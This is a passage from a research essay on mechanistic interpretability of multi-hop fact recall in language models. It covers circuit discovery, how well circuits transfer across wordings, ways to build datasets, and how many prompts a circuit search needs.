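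Some early answers may also be noise. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. The study uses Biran and colleagues' setup, which gives 96 continuations for each layer of the original prompt in a 32-layer model. If a common answer appeared by chance in 0.5% of continuations, and the continuations were independent, it would appear at least once in 38% of sets of 96. The real share is probably lower because the continuations resemble one another, but a false match does more damage when the earliest appearance is what gets recorded.

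To reduce this noise, the experimenters discarded the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. When they ranked all continuations together, the first bridge in Llama 3's four-hop questions appeared at layer 5.93 and the answer at layer 5.76, so the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they ranked them within each question, the gap was 0.8 layers. The order stayed the same, but a difference of 0.2 layers is weak evidence about how the model works.

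Natural wording also makes it harder to know where to look for the bridge. If a question names the head entity before the relations, the first lookup has to happen at a later token. The experimenters would miss it because they applied Patchscopes at only two positions. Even if the answer appears before the bridge at the head entity, it could still appear after the bridge at another token.

The interventions are the best reason to doubt that the inversion shows how Llama 3 reaches its answers. The experimenters added random noise to the head entity's input embedding, saved the resulting activations and copied them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, changing early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the answer more than changing them at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, changes at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than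 changes at the head entity. The early signal near the end of the question therefore seems to matter less in Llama 3, the model whose average order reversed.

Compared with Biran and colleagues' study, these experiments changed both the wording and the number of hops:

| | One template | Several natural wordings |
|---|---|---|
| **Two hops** | bridge first on average | bridge first on average |
| **Four hops** | not tested in either study | answer first on average in Llama 3, bridge first in GPT-J |

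The top row suggests that natural wording alone doesn't reverse the average order. To see whether longer chains do, an experimenter could extend the same two-hop questions to three and four hops within one template, then repeat the test in other wordings. This would keep the early facts the same, whereas MQuAKE's two-hop and four-hop questions may differ in their relations and in how easy their answers are to guess.

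### A circuit analysis of GPT-2 Large

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, published in April 2026, also uses MQuAKE, but it studies circuits instead of decoded entities. It took 100 random two-hop items and searched for a circuit for each one in GPT-2 Large (36 layers, 774 million parameters). The search used EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

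The prompts were closer to templates than to natural questions. The experimenters joined each item's two facts into one unfinished statement and had ChatGPT write a matching version about someone else. In one pair, the expected completion of the clean prompt is the head of state of Fernando Santos's country (Marcelo de Sousa), and the expected completion of the corrupted prompt is the head of state of Lionel Messi's country (Javier Milei).

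GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023, so the second answer can't have been in the model's training data. The experimenters did not limit the items to ones the model answered correctly, and they report no accuracy for the unedited model on the 100 items. That accuracy may well be low, because in Sakarvadia and colleagues' tests, the same size of GPT-2 assigned an average probability of 0.2% to the correct answers on automatically generated multi-hop prompts.

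The analysis measures the difference between the logits of the two names, so it can produce results even when the model can't answer the question. A model that can't name either president might still give a Portuguese first name a higher logit after a prompt about a Portuguese football coach. Heads that restore this difference would then count as part of the two-hop reasoning circuit.

The experimenters restored one attention head at a time and found 54 heads with an effect of at least 1% on average. They sorted these by whether a head had more than twice as much effect on one entity as on the other:

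| Entity more affected | Heads | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 14 | 23 |
| Final answer | 9 | 31 |
| Neither | 31 | not reported |

The difference of eight layers is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). However, the experimenters measured the effect on the bridge with a separate first-hop question, such as one asking for Santos's country, and the effect on the answer with the two-hop prompt. The result therefore shows that the first-hop question depends on somewhat earlier heads than the two-hop question, but not that the model finds Portugal first when it answers the two-hop question.

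The claim that two-hop questions use additional components in the middle and later layers comes from only one comparison. That comparison is between a circuit for the two-hop chain from the video game *Crysis 2* through its developer, Crytek, to "English" and a circuit for the single step from Crytek to "English".

An editing experiment indirectly supports the circuits. GPT-2 Large answered 67.7% of multi-hop questions correctly after the experimenters taught it new facts by training only the components in each circuit. It answered 39.3% correctly when they trained the whole model, and 15.1% when they trained a random set of connections of the same size. The search evidently found useful places to edit, but components with large gradients might respond well to training even if the unedited model doesn't use them to combine facts.

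### Does each wording have its own circuit?

If circuits depend on wording, a circuit found with one template may not describe how the model handles a natural question. One way to investigate this is to measure how many connections two circuits share. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number that are in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each. If they share 60, they have 140 distinct edges in total, and the index is 60/140, or 0.43. If they share only 5, the index is 5/195, or 0.03. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge circuit, the index is only 0.25.

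Wu and colleagues used this index to find the near-zero overlap between circuits for two groups of subject–verb agreement templates. They searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences, making the circuits large enough that faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of its ideal value. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped substantially.

The circuits also depended on the template in Pythia 160M and in two other tasks: naming the person who receives something, and completing a range of years with a later year. None of the three tasks requires a model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another. These results are a reason to test whether wording affects multi-hop circuits, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

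Wording could well matter more for two-hop questions, because word order can change where each lookup happens. The model might use the same fact-retrieving MLPs for both word orders but different attention heads to move the results. A single overlap index for the whole circuit would not show this difference, so it helps to calculate overlap separately for MLPs and attention heads.

A low index can also come from an unstable search. Circuits found by EAP-IG change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same template, and Wu and colleagues developed another method partly to reduce this variation. The overlap between circuits for two wordings is therefore meaningful only when compared with the overlap between circuits for two samples of one wording.

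*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses a weaker comparison, finding that 200 circuits for MQuAKE items overlapped more than random sets of components of the same size. This would also occur if the circuits shared only the general-purpose components that a model needs for almost any task. Comparing them with circuits for an unrelated task in the same model would show how much of the overlap is specific to factual questions.

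### Circuits that transfer

Low overlap between circuits found on two wordings doesn't prove that either circuit fails on the other wording. If several components can do the same job, two searches may select different ones, and each selection might still affect the answer in both wordings. A direct test is to find a circuit on one template, then intervene on the same components in new sentences.

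In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) identified a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B. They used sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The circuit has only 18 neurons and one attention head.

They measured the model's preference G as the average log ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. To test necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages. To test sufficiency, they replaced them with the activations from the sentence with the other subject:

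necessity = (G − G with averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with swapped activations) / (G − G for the other sentence)

On the original template, G was 3.48, and it was −3.48 for the other sentence. Averaging the circuit's activations reduced G to 0.76, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping them changed G to −2.29, so sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83%. The same components had similar effects in other sentences:

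| Sentences | Pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| Clause with the noun as its subject | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Clause with the noun as its object | 192 | 76% | 80% |
| No words between noun and verb | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from WikiText | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The WikiText result is direct evidence that a circuit found with a template can operate in natural text, although the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. This result is compatible with the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small because the studies used different models and different kinds of components. The sentences that Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tested may also mostly belong to one group of wordings, and the adverb sentences to another.

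Attention heads that copy repeated patterns also transfer to natural text. In a sequence such as A B … A, these induction heads attend from the second A to the earlier B and help the model predict B again. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used sequences of random tokens to identify four induction heads in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on these sequences from 4.8% to zero. On web text, at positions where the correct next token had already appeared, removing them affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

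This comparison uses a single random set of heads, which can be misleading. When Xu repeated a similar control with nine random sets in Pythia 1B, the model's accuracy on random-token sequences ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% when no heads were removed. The web-text result would be more convincing with several random sets.

Copying a repeated token is also much simpler than combining two facts, because it depends on where tokens occur and a head can do it without interpreting the sentence. Agreement is simpler than two-hop recall too, because the model only has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. We can't assume from either result that multi-hop circuits will transfer. According to Xu, tasks that combine several operations depend on different attention patterns in different model families, and a search pattern that works for one family may fail for another.

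### A transfer test for multi-hop circuits

A multi-hop circuit should pass the same kind of test, on wordings and composition types that the experimenter did not use to find it. For example, the experimenter could find a circuit with "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and similar prompts about other cities, then keep the list of components fixed and intervene on new prompts:

| New prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit transfers |
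|---|---|---|
| "Dallas is in the state whose capital is" | change Texas to California in the components that carry the state | "Sacramento" |
| A natural question about the capital of Dallas's state | the same change | "Sacramento" |
| "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" | disable the heads that carried the state | "Yoko Ono" becomes less likely |
| "The mayor of the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | change Texas to California | the mayor of Sacramento |

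We shouldn't expect every component to transfer to every prompt. The MLPs that turn Texas into Austin should still matter when the wording changes but the facts stay the same, but they should have little effect on the question about "Imagine", which uses different facts. Only the heads that carry the bridge entity could plausibly do the same job for states and for musicians. If disabling these heads also makes the model worse at completing "The spouse of the singer called John Lennon is", they are probably part of ordinary fact lookup.

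The longer chain tests whether the model uses Texas to find Austin before it looks up the mayor. If replacing Texas with another state in the model's representations changes the mayor to match, later lookups depend on the first bridge, even if Patchscopes detects the answer in an earlier layer. If the mayor stays the same, the model may have reached the answer by another route, or the replacement may have missed some of the places where the model represents Texas.

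The model has to answer each new prompt correctly before any intervention. Disabling several random sets of heads from the same layers should have much less effect than disabling the circuit's heads. Natural questions also need a consistent ending, because after a question mark a model may begin its reply with "The" or a line break. The experimenter could add "Answer:" to every prompt and check that the next token starts the answer.

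If an intervention fails when the prompt is reworded, the same components may be performing the same function at different tokens. The experimenter should intervene on those components at other positions before concluding that the circuit is specific to the template. Changing the components too would make this a search for a new circuit instead of a test of the original one.

Kim and colleagues' multilingual experiment comes closest to this test, since disabling one set of heads harmed two-hop answers in five languages. But the researchers had chosen those heads because they scored highly in all five. Choosing heads using four languages and testing them in the fifth would show whether they also matter in a language that wasn't used to select them.

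## How should controlled and natural examples be combined in one dataset?

A transfer test needs both controlled and natural examples, and these differ in more than their wording. An experimenter who builds a dataset makes at least four separate choices:

| Choice | Controlled | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model learned the facts | fine-tuning, or training from scratch | pretraining |
| Whether the two facts appeared together | never, by design | unknown, and often yes |
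| Wording | one template | questions as people would ask them |
| Token positions | the same in every prompt | different from prompt to prompt |

"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has controlled wording and positions, but the model learned its facts from unknown documents. An experimenter could do the opposite and teach a model about Russ, Hay and Showing, then ask about them in twenty natural phrasings. It is best to change one choice at a time. If a circuit found with invented facts in a template fails on natural questions about real people, all four choices have changed and we can't tell which one caused the failure.

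Naturally worded prompts can still be analysed by token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, divide each prompt into labelled spans using a schema. For the Dallas question, the spans might be the head entity, the first relation, the second relation and the final token. They add up a connection's importance within each span and then average over prompts, so "Dallas" and "Salt Lake City" are treated as the same position although they differ in length. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so questions that begin with the city and questions that end with it need separate schemas.

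Ignoring token positions can hide important connections. If a connection has an importance of +100 at one token and −100 at another, the sum is zero. Haklay and colleagues measured this cancellation in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while changing only the sample of prompts changed 3.9%.

### What each kind of example rules out

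| Examples | Rival explanation they rule out | Explanations they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, in combinations absent from training | The model memorised the answer | The circuit exists only because of how the experimenter trained the model. If the facts are in the prompt, the model may have searched the text without recalling anything |
| Mixed facts (invented first, real second) | The model learned a link between head and answer in pretraining | The model guessed a common answer. Real first facts may work differently |
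| Templated real facts | Fine-tuning created the circuit | Head–answer association, direct lookup, or a circuit that works for only one template |
| Natural questions | The circuit works only for the template used to find it | Associations and guesses, questions that need only one lookup, or the same components acting at different tokens |

Natural questions rule out the rival explanation they are meant to address only if the circuit passes the causal tests on those questions. If the circuit fails, the result is much harder to interpret.

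Mixed facts are the only examples in the table that require a model to recall a pretrained fact as the second hop and also rule out a memorised answer to the whole question. Llama 3 8B answered more of these questions after it learned the invented facts, so at least some models can combine invented and pretrained facts often enough to study.

### A combined specification

The following design is my own synthesis, and I don't know of a study that has tested it as a whole. It has four parts, shown here for state capitals:

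| Part | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Templated core | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | find the circuit |
| Matched single-hop controls | "The capital of the state called Texas is" and "The name of the state containing Dallas is" | identify components that ordinary lookup also needs |
| Mixed-fact set | "The capital of the state containing Orvale is" (an invented town) | test the circuit where the model can't have memorised the answer |
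| Held-out natural set | "What's the capital of the state Oakland is in? Answer:" | causal tests only |

For the mixed-fact set, the experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the model on facts such as "Orvale is in the state of Texas". Each invented town should have two such facts, for example its own state and the state where its founder was born. If Orvale's founder was born in Ohio, the capital of the town's state is Austin and the capital of the founder's birth state is Columbus. A model that has only linked "Orvale" to Austin will get the question about the founder wrong. Assigning the states at random and asking all the questions before fine-tuning gives a baseline for guessing.

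Fine-tuning can also damage a circuit, so the experimenter should first check that the circuit in the fine-tuned copy still works on the templated core. Shi's modified training would be a sensible choice here because it gives the model a usable state for the bridge.

The experimenter finds the circuit on one portion of the data and tests it on others:

| Split by | Discovery | Test | What a failure would suggest |
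|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | half of the states, with all their cities | the other states | the circuit depends on particular facts |
| Template | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "Dallas is in the state whose capital is" | the circuit depends on the wording |
| Composition type | six types | two other types | the circuit depends on particular relations |

All cities in a state should be on the same side of the split, because splitting by head entity alone lets the discovery and test sets share facts. For example, a question about Dallas in the discovery set and one about Houston in the test set both use the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. A circuit could pass by containing the components that store this one fact. The experimenter should run each test separately before combining them, and set aside some discovery questions for choosing the size of the circuit.

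Researchers should report every result separately for each composition type, with the number of questions used. An overall average can hide failure on most types when one type dominates the dataset, as year questions do in SOCRATES. If a single figure is necessary, it should weight each type equally.

### How many questions survive the filters?

Suppose an experimenter generates 1,000 candidate questions, divided equally among eight composition types. With illustrative rates, and assuming that knowledge of the two facts is independent, the losses are:

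| Step | Share that passes | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | | 1,000 |
| Model knows the first fact | 60% | 600 |
| Model knows the second fact | 50% | 300 |
| Two-hop answer is correct | 30% | 90 |
| Passes the shortcut filters | 85% | about 76 |

That leaves fewer than 10 questions of each type, or fewer than five if the experimenter reserves half for testing. To have 100 usable questions of each type, the experimenter would need 800 / 0.0765, or about 10,500 candidates. A separate test set of the same size would double the number of candidates needed. These rates aren't especially pessimistic, since only about 4% of the English items remained for Llama 3.1 70B in Kim and colleagues' multilingual study, compared with nearly 8% here.

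In practice, the two kinds of knowledge are probably not independent. A model trained on a lot of text about a famous film is likely to answer correctly both who directed it and where the director was born. More than 300 questions would then pass the knowledge checks, but they would be even more concentrated on famous entities.

### Selection bias

The 76 remaining questions are those on which the model recalls both facts, combines them correctly and shows no detected shortcut, so they are not a random sample of the original 1,000. A circuit found on them applies only to successes on well-known facts. Even if its faithfulness is 0.9, it may not explain anything about the 210 questions on which the model recalled both facts but answered incorrectly.

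Keeping only correct predictions is normal in circuit research. Haklay and colleagues do this for a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. This filtering has little effect when a model nearly always succeeds, but it can remove most of the data on two-hop questions.

It can also unbalance a dataset that began with equal numbers of each type. Suppose two types have 125 candidates each and the same rates as before, except that the model combines the facts 50% of the time for one type and 10% for the other. About 16 questions of the easier type and three of the harder type remain. The easier type makes up more than 80% of the combined data, so an average over both types mostly reflects the circuit for the easier one.

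The best remedy is to keep the 210 failures as a separate labelled set and repeat the interventions on them. If strengthening the bridge at the last token corrects many of these answers, the circuit is probably present but too weak. If it has no effect, the model may lack a usable second lookup. As with the deletion tests, recording the probability of the correct answer would reveal near misses, where most of the circuit may be working. The experimenter can also count how often each entity appears in a large text corpus and report how much more famous the surviving entities are than the rejected ones.

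### Automatic dataset checks

Software can do part of this preparation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that builds prompt pairs from a table of data. The user writes templates for the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt and their answers, and CircuitKIT fills them in row by row. By default, it drops every pair whose prompts differ in token count, because the usual search methods compare activations position by position.

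In one of their tests, on harmful and harmless requests, 265 of 334 rows (79%) remained after this step. A similar loss would reduce the 76 questions to about 60, or seven or eight per type. It would also increase the selection bias. For example, the pair Dallas and Oakland could stay if each name is a single token, but Dallas and Salt Lake City would have to be removed.

CircuitKIT can also grade a dataset before a search. It checks, among other things, that:

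- the paired prompts have equal lengths;
- each answer is a single token;
- the model answers correctly often enough;
- the two prompts produce a clear difference in logits;
- the classes are balanced and the pairs are unique.

The verdict is green if the dataset passes, yellow if the search may be noisy and red if the dataset is unsuitable. This helps avoid wasting computation on a broken dataset, but none of the checks that Seth and colleagues name tests for shortcuts. For example, the pair of questions about the universities of Warsaw and Vienna could pass every check, even though the model only has to copy a city's name. Shortcuts could even improve the verdict, since they make a model more accurate and increase the difference in logits.

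The listed checks also don't establish whether the model knows each fact separately, and the templates don't require the user to name a bridge. A green verdict therefore means a search can run on the data, but the circuit it returns may be unrelated to composition. The experimenter has to supply the knowledge checks, shortcut filters and matched controls.

### How many prompts does a circuit search need?

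I know of no established minimum number of prompts, and the usual numbers come from much simpler tasks than two-hop recall. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses 100 prompts per task and random seed for each search method, and keeps them separate from the evaluation prompts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses 150 or 250, depending on the task. Seth and colleagues mostly use 256, Haklay and colleagues use 500 for year completion, and Wu and colleagues use samples of 1,000 to test whether their circuits are stable.

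A better guide is how much the importance of a connection varies between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small. When they patched each connection exactly, the standard deviation was often about half of the mean. When they used a fast estimate based on gradients, it often exceeded the mean. For n independent prompts, the standard error of the average, as a share of the mean, is:

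relative error = (standard deviation / mean) / √n

| Prompts | Standard deviation is half the mean | Standard deviation equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 32% |
| 25 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 5% |

Ten questions per type would therefore give very rough estimates, especially with the fast method. Even 100 may be too few, because a search compares thousands of connections with a cutoff, and a small error can move a connection across it. Two-hop questions are also often not independent. Ten questions about cities in Texas all use the same second fact, so they provide less information than ten questions about different states. Because there are only 50 states, this composition type has at most 50 different second facts, however many cities the experimenter adds.

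The experimenter can also measure stability directly. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100 new samples from the dataset with replacement, repeating the search on each, and calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits is above 0.8. They stress that this threshold is tentative. Across their models and tasks, the average was 0.561.

A high index can be misleading if the circuits are large. Seth and colleagues report values of 0.80 to 0.92 in six model families, but they used only three samples and compared whole components instead of connections. In Llama 3.2 1B, their circuits kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. Two random selections of this size would share about 49% of all components and together cover 91%, which gives an index of 0.49 / 0.91, or 0.54.

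In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an average index of 0.799. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between templates for subject–verb agreement, but the two results are not directly comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not reword the prompts for that task. Until someone compares circuits across templates on two-hop questions, it is safer to search for a circuit in each template separately and test it on the other templates.

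Unstable circuits can still be useful. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a repeated token, using tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The 75 circuits they found in five Pythia models looked different for rare and common tokens, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their method correctly detected two mechanisms in these models.

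The experiment supports repeating a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. It doesn't show that models use the same circuit for famous and obscure people, because copying a token requires no stored facts. Makou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they scored circuits with every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the search had chosen. An experimenter who wants to test a route from the bridge to the second lookup should keep only the chosen connections, since the extra ones could supply a direct lookup.

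I would start with at least 100 usable two-hop questions per composition type and then measure how much the circuit changes between samples. If it changes too much, adding new bridge entities will probably help more than adding new head entities for the same bridges.

### When to favour control and when realism

The right balance depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. Showing that a model can combine two facts without a memorised answer requires control over the facts. A mixed-fact set in one template is enough for this, and natural wording would only add other reasons for failure. Templated real facts are a better choice for finding which attention heads carry the bridge entity, because aligned positions and matched single-hop controls matter most there.

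Realism matters more when the goal is to use the circuit, for example to predict which questions a model will get wrong. The test questions should then be a representative sample of real users' questions, including ones the model gets wrong. A circuit with high faithfulness on questions about state capitals would help little if most users ask about films and musicians.

If there is time for only one addition to a templated core, it should test the most plausible rival explanation. For state capitals, I would add mixed facts first, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents. Such co-occurrence is much rarer for the year questions in SOCRATES, so a second template would be more informative for them.

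Natural questions are usually a poor place to start searching for a circuit, even when they are the eventual target, because averaging over many wordings can mix several mechanisms. Methods that need only a single prompt and no corrupted version are an exception, such as the neuron tracing that Arora and colleagues applied to the Dallas question. An experimenter could run it on individual natural questions and check whether it finds the same neurons as on the template.
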